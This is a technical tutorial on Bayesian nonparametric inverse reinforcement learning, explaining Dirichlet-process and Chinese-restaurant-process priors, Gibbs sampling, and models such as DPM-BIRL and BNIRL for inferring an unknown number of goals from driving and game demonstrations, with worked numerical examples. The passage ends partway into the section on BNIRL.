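# Bayesian nonparametric priors for inferring an unbounded number of goals

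## Inferring goals from behaviour with the Dirichlet process

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. A reward function assigns each state, or each state and action, a number for how much the agent values it. Most methods assume that a single reward function explains all the data. Bayesian nonparametric priors are used when there are several reward functions and their number is unknown. With such a prior, a program infers the number of reward functions along with the functions themselves, and the number can grow as more data come in. Most of this work builds on the Dirichlet process, which T. S. Ferguson formalised in 1973.

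Suppose a program is given several hundred recordings of drives through one city, without the drivers' names, and must group them by what the driver wanted, without knowing how many different goals there are. Some drivers wanted to arrive quickly, while others wanted to stay well clear of other cars. Sorting the recordings by driver would not be enough even if the names were available, because one person can want different things on different days. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who heads safely to the store one day and rushes to a meeting on another. *LiMIIRL* (2021) describes finding distinct driving styles in a large set of real GPS tracks.

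### From actions to rewards

The usual mathematical description of such a setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the car is, its speed, what surrounds it), a set of actions (brake, accelerate, change lane), the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Add a reward function R and one can work out how good every action is. The value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible:

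Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′)

Here V(s′) is the best total the agent can expect from s′ onwards. A recorded sequence of states and actions is called a demonstration, or trajectory, so each drive in the pile is one demonstration.

Going backwards from actions to R is hard because many reward functions fit the same actions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a world of four states in which the agent keeps returning to one particular state. From there its preferred action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each. A high reward on any of the three would explain the behaviour. Their answer is to stop looking for a single reward function and compute a probability for each candidate, using Bayes' rule:

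P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the plausibility of the reward function R before seeing the demonstrations D. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability of those demonstrations if R were the agent's reward function.

The likelihood needs an assumption about how reliably people act on what they want. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning mostly uses the softmax likelihood, under which an agent chooses better actions exponentially more often:

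P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(β Q(s, b)) over all actions b available in s)

The confidence parameter β sets how reliably the agent chooses the better option. Suppose a driver can either change lane or stay put, and changing lane is worth one unit more. The driver changes lane half the time with β = 0, about 73% of the time with β = 1, and about 95% of the time with β = 3. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves these probabilities unchanged, so modellers cannot distinguish strong preferences from careful execution from behaviour alone, and they often fix β.

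Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the agent is trying to collect reward, not exploring, and that its policy stays the same over time. Given R, each choice is then independent of the others, so the likelihood of a whole drive is the product of the probabilities of its individual choices.

The softmax rule has some experimental support as a model of human behaviour. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several experiments in which the rule allowed accurate learning from human demonstrations or predicted human actions. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still assumes the rule, and points out that the Bayesian framework also works with other models of behaviour if the likelihood is changed to match.

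The softmax rule has a known flaw, which Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, call label bias. The rule normalises at each choice separately, so the number of junctions along a route affects the route's probability. Suppose two equally good roads leave a car park. One runs straight to the destination, and the other forks in two, with each branch forking in two again, so there are five routes with the same total reward. The softmax rule gives the direct route probability 1/2 and each of the other four 1/8, whereas a rule that normalised over whole routes would give each of them 1/5.

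The prior P(R) encodes knowledge about likely goals. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution when nothing is known about the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplace distribution when most states probably have negligible reward. For planning problems, where a few goal states have high reward and the rest have almost none, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends. For adventure games, they use a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, because whether a door is locked stops mattering once the player has the treasure.

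### When the drives have different goals

All of this assumes that one reward function produced the data, which can fit badly when people have different goals. Suppose a stretch of motorway gives every driver ten choices between the fast lane and the slow lane. Half the drivers prefer the fast lane and half the slow one, and each takes the preferred lane 95% of the time. The choices split evenly overall, so the best single reward function assigns both lanes the same reward. It gives a drive with ten fast-lane choices a probability of (1/2)^10, about 0.001. A model with two reward functions, each behind half the drives, gives the same drive a probability of 0.5 × 0.95^10, about 0.30, which is some 300 times higher. The single reward function also describes a driver who is indifferent between lanes, although every driver in the data has a preference.

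In this example, the only evidence for two goals is that choices are consistent within each drive. If each drive had only one lane choice, both models would predict an even split and be indistinguishable.

Arora and colleagues found the same problem on a farm's processing line where people sort onions. Some workers both pick up onions to inspect them and roll onions along without lifting them, which is faster but less accurate. Because the two techniques trade off speed and accuracy differently, a single reward function cannot explain the mixture accurately. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to making a single reward function more elaborate by having it depend on finer details of the situation. They argue that the program then has to search a huge space of complicated reward functions, when much simpler ones would do if it first split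 the data into groups.

Fitting each drive separately wastes data. Choi and Kim (2012) note in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* that a single trajectory may hold too little information to determine a reward function. The model should pool evidence from drives with the same goal.

A mixture model does this pooling. In the version that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use, at most K reward functions generate the demonstrations, and each demonstration follows just one of them from start to finish. The model attributes each cluster of demonstrations to one goal. The algorithm alternates between computing the probability that each demonstration belongs to each of the K clusters and refitting each cluster's reward function to the demonstrations, weighted by those probabilities.

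This model has a fixed number of clusters, K, which someone chooses before inference starts. If K is too small, drivers with different goals have to share a reward function, and the motorway problem returns. If K is too large, the algorithm may split drivers who want the same thing and learn each group's reward function from less data. *A tutorial on Bayesian nonparametric models* (Gershman and Blei, 2012) describes the standard remedy, which is to fit the model for several values of K and compare the fits, with a penalty for complexity. But even a well-chosen K describes only the drives already collected, so if the next drive has a previously unseen goal, the model has no cluster for it.

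### The Dirichlet process

A prior for this problem should let drives share exactly the same goal and also allow new goals. Drawing each drive's reward function independently from a continuous prior prevents sharing, because two such draws have zero probability of being equal.

The Dirichlet process adds a layer between a base distribution G0 over reward functions and the reward function of each drive. The modeller supplies G0, which is typically the same prior P(R) as in the single-goal case. The process generates a new distribution G from G0, and each drive draws its reward function from G. This is useful because G is always discrete, with all its probability on a countable set of reward functions even when G0 is smooth, so draws from G repeat.

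Formally, split the space of reward functions into any finite number of regions A₁, …, Aᵣ. G follows a Dirichlet process with base distribution G0 and concentration parameter α if, for every such split,

(G(A₁), …, G(Aᵣ)) ~ Dirichlet(αG0(A₁), …, αG0(Aᵣ))

The Dirichlet distribution on the right is a distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. *Dirichlet Process* (Teh, 2010) explains how G0 and α affect G. The probability that G gives a region A averages G0(A), with variance G0(A)(1 − G0(A))/(α + 1), so a larger α holds G closer to G0. For example, if G0 puts 30% of its probability on reward functions that favour speed over distance from other cars, G's share for that region also averages 30%, with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points when α = 1 and under 5 points when α = 99. Even at α = 99, G is still a collection of separate points, but more of them have appreciable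 weight.

We can also build G directly, by stick-breaking. We start with a stick of length 1 and break off a fraction v₁ drawn from a Beta(1, α) distribution. The length of that piece is the probability of a first reward function drawn from G0. We then break a fraction v₂ off what remains for a second reward function, and continue forever. The k-th piece has length vₖ(1 − v₁)…(1 − vₖ₋₁). With α = 1, each break takes half the remaining stick on average, so the expected lengths are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a handful of the infinitely many reward functions hold nearly all the probability.

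### The Chinese restaurant process

For clustering drives, nobody needs to write down G at all. Averaging over every possible G leaves a simple rule for assigning items to clusters one at a time, called the Chinese restaurant process. The probabilists Lester Dubins and Jim Pitman named it in the early 1980s. According to Gershman and Blei, the seemingly infinite seating capacity of Chinese restaurants in San Francisco inspired them. Customers are items and tables are clusters. When n customers are already seated, the next one

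- joins a table where nₖ people sit with probability nₖ/(n + α), or
- sits at a new table with probability α/(n + α).

Each new table gets a reward function drawn from G0, and everyone at the table shares it.

A model with a fixed number of clusters, K, gives the same rule in the limit as K goes to infinity. *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (Neal, 2000) gives the cluster proportions a symmetric Dirichlet prior with parameter α/K. The next item then joins a cluster that holds nₖ of the n items so far with probability (nₖ + α/K)/(n + α). As K grows, the α/K term vanishes for any cluster already in use. Each empty cluster's probability also tends to zero, but the number of empty clusters grows with K, so their combined probability tends to α/(n + α).

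Here is one way that five drives might sit down when α = 1:

| Drive | Chance of joining A | Chance of joining B | Chance of a new cluster | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | – | 1 | opens A |
| 2 | 1/2 | – | 1/2 | joins A |
| 3 | 2/3 | – | 1/3 | opens B |
| 4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | joins A |
| 5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | joins B |

The probability of this seating is the product of the probabilities of each step, 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 1/5 = 1/60. Suppose the same drives arrive in reverse order and end up in the same clusters. Drive 5 opens a cluster, drive 4 opens another (1/2), drive 3 joins drive 5 (1/3), drive 2 joins drive 4 (1/4) and drive 1 joins drives 2 and 4 (2/5). The product is again 1/60.

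This holds in general. Gershman and Blei show that the probability of any grouping of n items into m clusters is

α^m × (n₁ − 1)! × … × (nₘ − 1)! / [α(α + 1)…(α + n − 1)]

and that only the number of clusters and their sizes appear in it. The property is exchangeability: the order of the data does not affect their joint probability. It makes computation much easier, as the sampler below relies on it, and it is also a substantive assumption about the drives. Shuffling the recordings must lose nothing. For a driver who grew more cautious over the year, it would lose something.

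The formula also gives uneven groupings higher probability. A particular split of five drives into four and one has probability 1/20, three times that of a particular split into three and two. Larger clusters gain new members faster, which Teh calls a rich-gets-richer effect.

Before we see what the drives contain, item i opens a new cluster with probability α/(α + i − 1), regardless of how many clusters already exist. The expected number of clusters after n items is therefore the sum of these probabilities for i from 1 to n.

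| Items | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 15.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 27.0 |

The expected number of goals grows roughly logarithmically with the number of drives. With α = 1, going from 100 drives to 1,000 adds only about 2.3 expected goals, and the thousandth drive has one chance in a thousand of opening a new cluster. The standard deviation at 100 drives is about 1.9, and the data can move the inferred number of goals well away from the prior average. Still, the prior favours some numbers of goals over others, even though it sets no upper limit. Someone who believes that new goals keep appearing at a steadier rate could use the Pitman–Yor process, which generalises the Dirichlet process with one more parameter. Teh recommends it for data with power-law patterns.

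Choosing α can be awkward, since few people have intuitions about concentration parameters. Neal mentions an equivalent quantity that is easier to think about, the prior probability that any two items share a cluster, which is 1/(1 + α). Setting α = 1 therefore means guessing that two randomly chosen drives have an even chance of sharing a goal. Alternatively, one can put a prior on α and infer it with everything else.

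### Two meanings of "unbounded"

The Dirichlet process leaves the number of goals in use unbounded, but the base distribution G0 determines what a goal can be. The model may therefore be unable to discover some goals, however many it uses.

Suppose the modeller describes rewards by six features of the road: whether the car collides, which of three lanes it is in, and which of two speeds it is doing. A reward function is then a list of six weights, and G0 is a distribution over such lists. The model can add any number of clusters, but each will still be a list of six weights. No such list can express the goal of a driver who takes the coast road for the view, and more data will not help, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that started at zero. Teh's result is that draws of G can approximate any distribution over the parameter space as closely as one likes, provided that G0's support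 covers the whole space. This result has the same limit, because the modeller has to choose the space first.

The number of reward functions a model allows is separate from how flexible each one is. A model with exactly three reward functions, each a flexible neural network, fixes the number but lets each function take many forms. A Dirichlet process over six weights allows an unbounded number of reward functions, but each is limited to what six weights can express. Because draws from G repeat, the process suits goals that recur. If a driver's taste for speed is slightly different on every trip, no two drives have the same reward function, and the assumption of shared goals is wrong.

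### Gibbs sampling

The prior and the likelihood determine the posterior over groupings, but the number of groupings grows too quickly to compute it by listing them all. There are 52 ways to group five drives, 115,975 ways to group ten, and about 52 trillion ways to group twenty. The usual alternative is Gibbs sampling, which approximates a posterior by repeatedly redrawing each unknown given the current values of the others. The sampler first removes one drive from its cluster. Exchangeability allows it to treat that drive as the last to arrive, so the restaurant rule gives the drive's prior probability of joining each cluster. The sampler multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the drive under that cluster's reward function, then draws a new assignment in proportion to the results. After doing this for every drive, it redraws each cluster's reward function given its current members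 and repeats the process. After enough rounds, it visits groupings roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and counting the clusters in each visited grouping gives a distribution over the number of goals.

Suppose we remove drive 5 from the table above, which leaves cluster A with three members and B with one. The drive has probability 0.001 under A's reward function, 0.3 under B's, and 0.02 on average over reward functions drawn from G0. The weights are then 3 × 0.001 for A, 1 × 0.3 for B and α × 0.02 for a new cluster. With α = 1, the drive goes to B about 93% of the time, to a new cluster 6% and to A 1%. A's greater size has little effect because the drive is 300 times as probable under B's reward function.

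The base distribution G0 affects the number of goals inferred as well as their content, because the probability of opening a new cluster depends on how well reward functions explain a drive when averaged over G0. If G0 is spread over a vast range of strange reward functions, most of them will explain any given drive badly. This lowers the average and makes new clusters less likely, even though α has not changed.

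That average is also the hard part to compute. Simple models have a formula for it, but reward functions generally don't, because the likelihood depends on Q, and finding Q for a new reward function means solving the decision problem again. Neal's simplest method avoids the average. It proposes a cluster for the drive from the restaurant rule, draws a reward function from G0 if the cluster is new, and accepts or rejects the move according to how well the proposed reward function explains the drive compared with the current one. Choi and Kim build on this method to group whole demonstrations.

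Samplers of this kind converge to the right posterior if they run long enough, but Gershman and Blei note that this can take a great many iterations and that it is difficult to tell when the sampler has converged. Moving one item at a time can contribute to slow convergence. Neal describes a version that stores a separate parameter for every item and gets stuck, because a group that shares a value can only change it by passing through improbable states in which its members disagree. Storing one parameter per cluster removes this obstacle because all the members change together.

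## Grouping whole demonstrations by reward function

In 2012, Choi and Kim combined the Dirichlet process with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in a model called DPM-BIRL. The model does not fix the number of reward functions in advance, but it assumes that each demonstration has only one. This assumption fails when a driver changes goals halfway through a drive, and handling that case requires dividing the demonstration into parts.

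### The model

As in the earlier example with six road features, a reward function in DPM-BIRL is a list of weights r, one for each feature. The model treats M demonstrations as the product of three steps:

1. Assign the demonstrations to clusters by the Chinese restaurant process with concentration parameter α.
2. For each cluster k, draw a list of weights rₖ from the base distribution G0. Choi and Kim mostly use an independent normal distribution for each weight, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
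3. Generate each demonstration's actions from the softmax likelihood, using its cluster's reward function and the confidence parameter β.

The posterior probability of a grouping together with its reward functions is then proportional to

P(grouping) × ∏ₖ [ P(rₖ) × ∏ₘ P(Xₘ | rₖ) ]

where the inner product covers the demonstrations Xₘ in cluster k. When α is below 1, splitting a cluster in two always lowers P(grouping). A split therefore has to pay for itself by making the demonstrations more probable.

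DPM-BIRL assumes that everyone has the same β. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) object in *TRAIL-IRL* that methods with this assumption can confuse differences in how randomly people act with differences in what they want. In their example, two shoppers want to reach the same electronics store. One walks straight there, while the other keeps turning into side corridors. DPM-BIRL can't give the erratic shopper a smaller β, but scaling down the rewards has the same effect. The model can therefore give the erratic shopper a scaled-down copy of the other's reward function and count their shared goal as two.

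### Updating the clusters

Choi and Kim sample from the posterior in rounds. Each round updates the cluster of every demonstration, then the weights of every cluster.

The cluster update is easiest to understand starting from a direct Gibbs step. In the previous section's example of five drives, removing drive 5 leaves cluster A with three members and cluster B with one. This time drive 5 fits neither cluster well, with likelihood 10⁻⁶ under A's reward function and 10⁻⁵ under B's. A new reward function drawn from G0 happens to give it likelihood 10⁻⁴. With α = 1, the direct step multiplies each likelihood by its restaurant weight, which gives 3 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.03, 0.09 and 0.88, so drive 5 will most likely open a new cluster.

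Neal proved that this step leaves the posterior unchanged even with a single fresh draw in place of the average over G0, provided that a drive already alone in its cluster uses its current reward function as the "new" candidate. Without this rule, a drive with a good reward function of its own would probably lose it in the next round. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses a direct step of this kind in its reimplementation of the model.

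Choi and Kim instead use the proposal method described earlier. It picks a cluster by the restaurant rule alone, then accepts the move with probability

min{1, P(Xₘ | proposed reward function) / P(Xₘ | current reward function)}

The cluster sizes do not appear in this ratio because the proposal probabilities already include them. If drive 5 is in B, the sampler proposes A with probability 3/5, but accepts only one time in ten because the drive is ten times less likely under A than under B. It proposes a new cluster with probability 1/5, and would certainly accept the fresh draw above.

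| | Cluster A | Cluster B | New cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood of drive 5 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Result of a direct Gibbs step | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Chance of proposing the cluster | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance of accepting it, starting from B | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Result of one proposal, starting from B | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.20 |

Both methods converge to the same posterior, but the proposal method moves more slowly. In this example it keeps the drive in B about three times in four. In Neal's comparison on nine data points, about five successive samples from the direct step gave as much information about the number of clusters as one independent sample. The proposal method took about eight, even though Neal allowed it four proposals per data point in each round.

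For reward functions, however, the proposal method takes less computation, because each new reward function requires solving the decision problem again. With 30 drives and α = 1, the direct step may need up to 30 new reward functions per round, one for each drive that shares a cluster. The proposal method suggests a new cluster for each drive with probability 1/30, so it needs about one new reward function per round.

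### Updating the reward functions

Once the drives have their clusters, the sampler moves each cluster's weights. It could propose a random step, but most random steps in a space of many weights make the fit worse. Choi and Kim use the slope of the posterior to choose a better direction:

r* = r + (τ²/2) ∇log f(r) + τε

Here f(r) is the prior probability of r times the likelihood of the cluster's demonstrations, ∇log f(r) is the gradient of its logarithm, τ sets the step size, and ε is standard normal noise. If τ = 0.2 and the slope of log f with respect to one weight is 10, the proposal raises that weight by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The sampler accepts or rejects the proposal by a Metropolis–Hastings rule, which compares f at the two points and corrects for uphill steps being more likely to be proposed than the steps back down.

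Suppose the drivers in a cluster take the left lane 95% of the time, and the cluster's current weights predict 60%. Raising the weight on the left lane would make the recorded choices more probable, so the likelihood term in the slope pushes that weight up. The normal prior pulls it back towards μ, more strongly the further it has moved. The noise keeps the sampler exploring the posterior, whereas plain gradient ascent would stop at a peak. Each update needs only one such step, so the sampler never has to solve a complete inverse reinforcement learning problem.

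### The prior for a new demonstration

To infer the goal behind a new demonstration after grouping M others, DPM-BIRL treats it as the restaurant's next customer. The new demonstration shares the reward function of cluster k with probability nₖ/(α + M), and gets a new one drawn from G0 with probability α/(α + M).

With α = 1 and nine drives in three equal clusters, each known goal has a prior probability of 30%, which leaves 10% for a goal not yet seen. A fixed set of goals leaves no probability for a new one. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues say this of their own method, which assumes that a new trajectory comes from the same population as the old ones and divides all the probability among the known clusters.

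The difference matters most when a new drive fits none of the known goals. Suppose its likelihood is 10⁻¹² under one of three equally common reward functions and 10⁻¹³ under each of the other two. A model limited to these three assigns the drive to the first with 83% probability, because the first fits ten times better than either of the others. If reward functions drawn from G0 give the drive an average likelihood of 10⁻⁸, DPM-BIRL assigns it to a new goal with over 99.9% probability.

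The posterior for the new demonstration averages over all the groupings the sampler visited, and Choi and Kim summarise it by its mean, a weighted average of reward functions. The mean is a sensible summary for a program that has to act on someone's behalf, because Babeş-Vroman and colleagues show that the best policy for the averaged reward function also has the highest expected reward, given the uncertainty about which goal is right. But it is a poor description of the person. If a driver might prefer the left lane or the right, the averaged reward function gives both lanes the same reward.

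To avoid further sampling, Choi and Kim also replace G0 in this calculation with a single reward function, the most probable one given the new demonstration alone. This shortcut favours new goals because Bayes' rule requires the average likelihood over G0, and a reward function chosen to fit the demonstration will usually give it a much higher likelihood than that average.

### The fixed-number rival

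Choi and Kim compare DPM-BIRL mainly with the mixture model that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues published a year earlier. The earlier model was meant for settings such as surveillance, where a program might learn the common intentions of people in a train station and then classify newcomers. It is fitted by expectation-maximisation (EM), the alternating procedure described earlier. EM first computes the probability that each demonstration belongs to each cluster, which is proportional to the cluster's overall share times the probability of the demonstration's actions under the cluster's reward function. It then resets each cluster's share to the average of its membership probabilities across demonstrations and refits the reward functions by gradient ascent.

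The algorithm starts from random shares and reward functions. It returns one estimate for each cluster, whereas DPM-BIRL returns a distribution. It can still treat a demonstration as ambiguous between goals, because it gives each demonstration a probability of belonging to each cluster. In one test on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles, one expert always avoided the puddles and another ignored them. Some of the second expert's paths missed the puddles by chance, and the algorithm split its probability for ambiguous paths between the two experts.

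That test also shows that K need not be exactly right. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues gave the algorithm 12 trajectories from two experts but set K = 5. It returned two distinct policies, and the other three were copies of them. In a driving simulator, a person drove in four styles, such as avoiding every collision or hitting every car, and the algorithm ran with K = 6. Clustering these drives helped it imitate a new drive better than ignoring them or treating them all as one expert's.

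The method is still in use. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) uses the same alternation to group demonstrations from students using a tutoring program, but fits each cluster differently.

### Experiments with DPM-BIRL

Choi and Kim compared DPM-BIRL with EM and with separate Bayesian inference for each demonstration. They measured how much value a program would lose, under the demonstrator's true reward function, by following the best policy for the learned reward function.

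The first comparison used an 8 × 8 grid divided into 16 square regions, each with its own reward weight. Each move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction instead. The trajectories were 40 steps long and came from three randomly generated reward functions, which gave most regions no reward. With only a few trajectories per reward function, neither DPM-BIRL nor EM grouped them well, and both lost about as much value as separate inference. With more trajectories, both improved on separate inference, and DPM-BIRL did better than EM with K set to 3, 6 or 9. DPM-BIRL also took much less computing time, because EM solves several complete inverse reinforcement learning problems in every iteration.

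The second comparison used a simulated three-lane highway. One driver liked to drive fast in the left lane, another in the right lane, and both avoided collisions. The third liked to drive slowly and hit other cars. Each driver contributed only three demonstrations of 40 steps. The table gives averages over ten data sets, with standard errors.

| Method | Value loss, original drives | Value loss, new drives | Clusters found |
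| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate inference | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.41 ± 0.00 | – |
| EM, K = 3 | 4.53 ± 0.96 | 4.14 ± 0.88 | 2.2 |
| EM, K = 6 | 0.89 ± 0.57 | 0.82 ± 0.53 | 3.1 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform prior | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.32 ± 0.04 | 3.3 |
| DPM-BIRL, normal prior | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 0.30 ± 0.04 | 3.1 |

On the original drives, DPM-BIRL lost about a third less value than separate inference because it pooled drives with the same goal. EM also pools drives, but with K = 3 it lost nearly nine times as much value as separate inference because it grouped drives with different goals.

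The third test used the video game *Mario Bros*. Four players each recorded three games. The expert collected coins and killed enemies, the coin collector avoided killing, the enemy killer avoided coins, and a player nicknamed Speedy Gonzales avoided both and ran for the end of the level. The reward functions had eight features. Choi and Kim had a simulator but no complete model of the game's transition probabilities, so they switched to an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no such model.

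| Player | DPM-BIRL | EM, K = 4 | EM, K = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Coin collector | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Enemy killer | 3, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Speedy Gonzales | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

Each number is the cluster of one game. DPM-BIRL found five clusters for the four players. Choi and Kim count one mistake, a game by the coin collector that was grouped with the expert's. The enemy killer's games are also split between two clusters. Both clusters give killing an enemy a reward of 1.00, but collecting a coin is worth −1.00 in one and −0.42 in the other. Three games are too few to tell whether the player minded coins less in one of them or the model split a single goal in two.

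Choi and Kim also built a small program that shows the probability that a player's behaviour belongs to each existing cluster or to a new one. They have released a video of the program and their Matlab code for DPM-BIRL.

### Local optima

These results favour DPM-BIRL, but they less clearly favour leaving the number of goals open. On the highway, K = 3 was the correct number, so a wrong K cannot explain why EM did so badly there. EM found only 2.2 clusters on average, so it often failed to use all three. Choi and Kim attribute this to convergence to a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

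The motorway example from the previous section shows how this can happen. Half the drivers prefer the fast lane and half the slow lane. Suppose the random start gives cluster 1 a reward function that values both lanes equally, and cluster 2 one that strongly favours the hard shoulder, where nobody drives. Every drive is more likely under cluster 1, so cluster 1 receives nearly all the weight. Refitting cluster 1 still gives both lanes equal reward, because the drivers' choices split evenly. The drives have so little weight in cluster 2 that its reward function barely changes, so the next iteration assigns nearly the same weights.

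More clusters give EM more random starting points, which makes it more likely that one lands near each goal. Moving from K = 3 to K = 6 cut EM's loss on the highway from 4.53 to 0.89. That removes about 87% of the gap between EM and DPM-BIRL, even though K is still fixed in advance. The remaining gap of 0.54 is smaller than the standard error of EM's average, so it is weak evidence of any real difference. DPM-BIRL also differs from EM in using a prior over rewards and averaging over a posterior. Choi and Kim do not report the cleanest test, which would run the same Bayesian sampler with K fixed at 3. Such a run is possible because Neal's algorithms have counterparts for a fixed number of clusters.

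In *Mario Bros*, Choi and Kim restarted EM 100 times to reduce the problem. Even with K = 8, EM used just three clusters and grouped two of the enemy killer's games with Speedy Gonzales's. Using a spare cluster can't lower the maximum likelihood, so this too looks more like a failed search than a limit on K. Another remedy is a better starting point for EM, which *LiMIIRL* gets by first clustering the demonstrations by their features.

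*Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2017) comes closest to a clean test. It compares two versions of the same method, one with a fixed number of clusters and one with an open number, on 50 simulated drives, 25 aggressive and 25 evasive. Given the correct K = 2, the fixed-number version often put every drive in one cluster and learned a single compromise reward function. The open-number version avoided this, starting with many clusters and reducing them to two in fewer than 20 iterations.

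Leaving the number of groups open therefore helped even when the right number was known in advance, because it let the search escape bad groupings. DPM-BIRL can escape them in the same way. In the motorway example, it may propose a new reward function that favours the fast lane. A drive with ten fast-lane choices has probability 0.60 under that function and 0.001 under the indifferent one, so the sampler accepts the proposal, and other drives can then join the new group.

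This works only if draws from the prior, G0, are good often enough. Neal warns that the parameters that suit a particular item may occupy only a small part of the prior, especially when the data have many dimensions, so a few draws may all miss that part. With α = 1, DPM-BIRL proposes about one new cluster per round across all the drives. If only one in 10,000 reward functions drawn from G0 suits a given drive, the sampler may need about 10,000 rounds to find one.

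### Changing the inference method

Rajasekaran and colleagues keep the Chinese restaurant process but replace the Bayesian treatment of rewards with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This method looks for reward weights whose policy matches the average features of the demonstrations and is otherwise as random as possible. Each demonstration has a probability of belonging to each cluster, as in EM, and always some probability of starting a new one. These small probabilities would otherwise create many nearly empty clusters, each with its own decision problem to solve. In each iteration, the algorithm removes most of these clusters by resampling each demonstration's cluster probabilities. It also takes one gradient step on each reward function instead of fitting it fully.

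Over 100 runs on an 8 × 8 grid, this method took an average of 7 iterations to find the right number of clusters, compared with 13 for Choi and Kim's. The test was unusual in having three reward functions and only one trajectory from each, so the correct clustering put every trajectory in its own cluster. The two methods also do different amounts of work per iteration.

A second set of 50 drives came from a robot simulator, where Rajasekaran and colleagues again expected two clusters. They got five, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 drives. The two large clusters matched the evasive and aggressive styles. Rajasekaran and colleagues attribute the other ten drives to inconsistent behavior by the simple controller that produced them. They consider it useful that the method separates such drives, because this keeps them from distorting the two main reward functions. However, the method overestimated the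 number of goals.

Arora and colleagues also use maximum entropy, partly to avoid the label bias of the softmax rule. They cluster the demonstrations and fit the reward functions in a single optimisation problem instead of alternating between the two. The objective rewards high entropy in the distribution over trajectories within each cluster and low entropy in the clusters' shares. Two equal clusters have an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 split has 0.33, and a single cluster has zero. The second term therefore favours few clusters, as the restaurant process does in DPM-BIRL. The solution is one grouping with one set of reward functions, and its clusters' shares add up to one, leaving no probability for an unseen goal.

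They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that sorted onions using the two techniques they had seen workers use. Averaged over five runs, the new method lost less value than DPM-BIRL at every amount of data, and EM did much worse than both, probably again because of local optima. The new method found two clusters in most runs and one in a few. The gains on the sorting task were small. In a batch with 12 blemished onions, the robot removed 3 by careful inspection after learning with the new method and 2 after DPM-BIRL, while the expert removed 4. With the rolling technique, the figures were 6, 5 and 8.

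All of these models use rewards that are linear in hand-chosen features. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) replaces these linear rewards with neural networks. A network shared by all clusters turns the raw features of a state into more useful ones, and a smaller network for each cluster turns those into rewards. A new cluster adds only a small network, and every demonstration helps train the shared network. Bighashdel and colleagues argue that posterior sampling converges too slowly for so many parameters, so they sample only the cluster assignments, using the Chinese restaurant process, and train the networks by gradient steps. One of their two algorithms draws each assignment directly, and the other proposes a cluster from the prior and accepts it by likelihood ratio, as Choi and Kim do.

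## Dividing a demonstration into subgoals

A recording might show a delivery van leaving its depot, stopping for petrol, visiting a customer and returning. DPM-BIRL infers one reward function for the whole recording. BNIRL, Michini and How's model from the same year, assigns each action to a goal, so one recording can contain several goals. It clusters state-action pairs, each consisting of a state and the demonstrator's action there.

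### The model

A subgoal in BNIRL is one state g, and its reward function is as simple as possible:

R(s) = c if s = g, and 0 in every other state

Here c is a positive constant. As in DPM-BIRL, the Chinese restaurant process groups the items and the softmax likelihood generates the actions, but the items are now state-action pairs. Each cluster k draws its subgoal gₖ from a prior P(g) over states, which serves as the base distribution G0. The joint probability of the actions, the grouping and the subgoals is

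P(grouping) × ∏ₖ [ P(gₖ) × ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, gₖ) ]

where the inner product covers the pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ) in cluster k. Michini and How describe this as a probability of states and actions together. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* that it covers only the actions and takes the states as given. The model can explain why the van turned left at a junction, but not how it came to be there.

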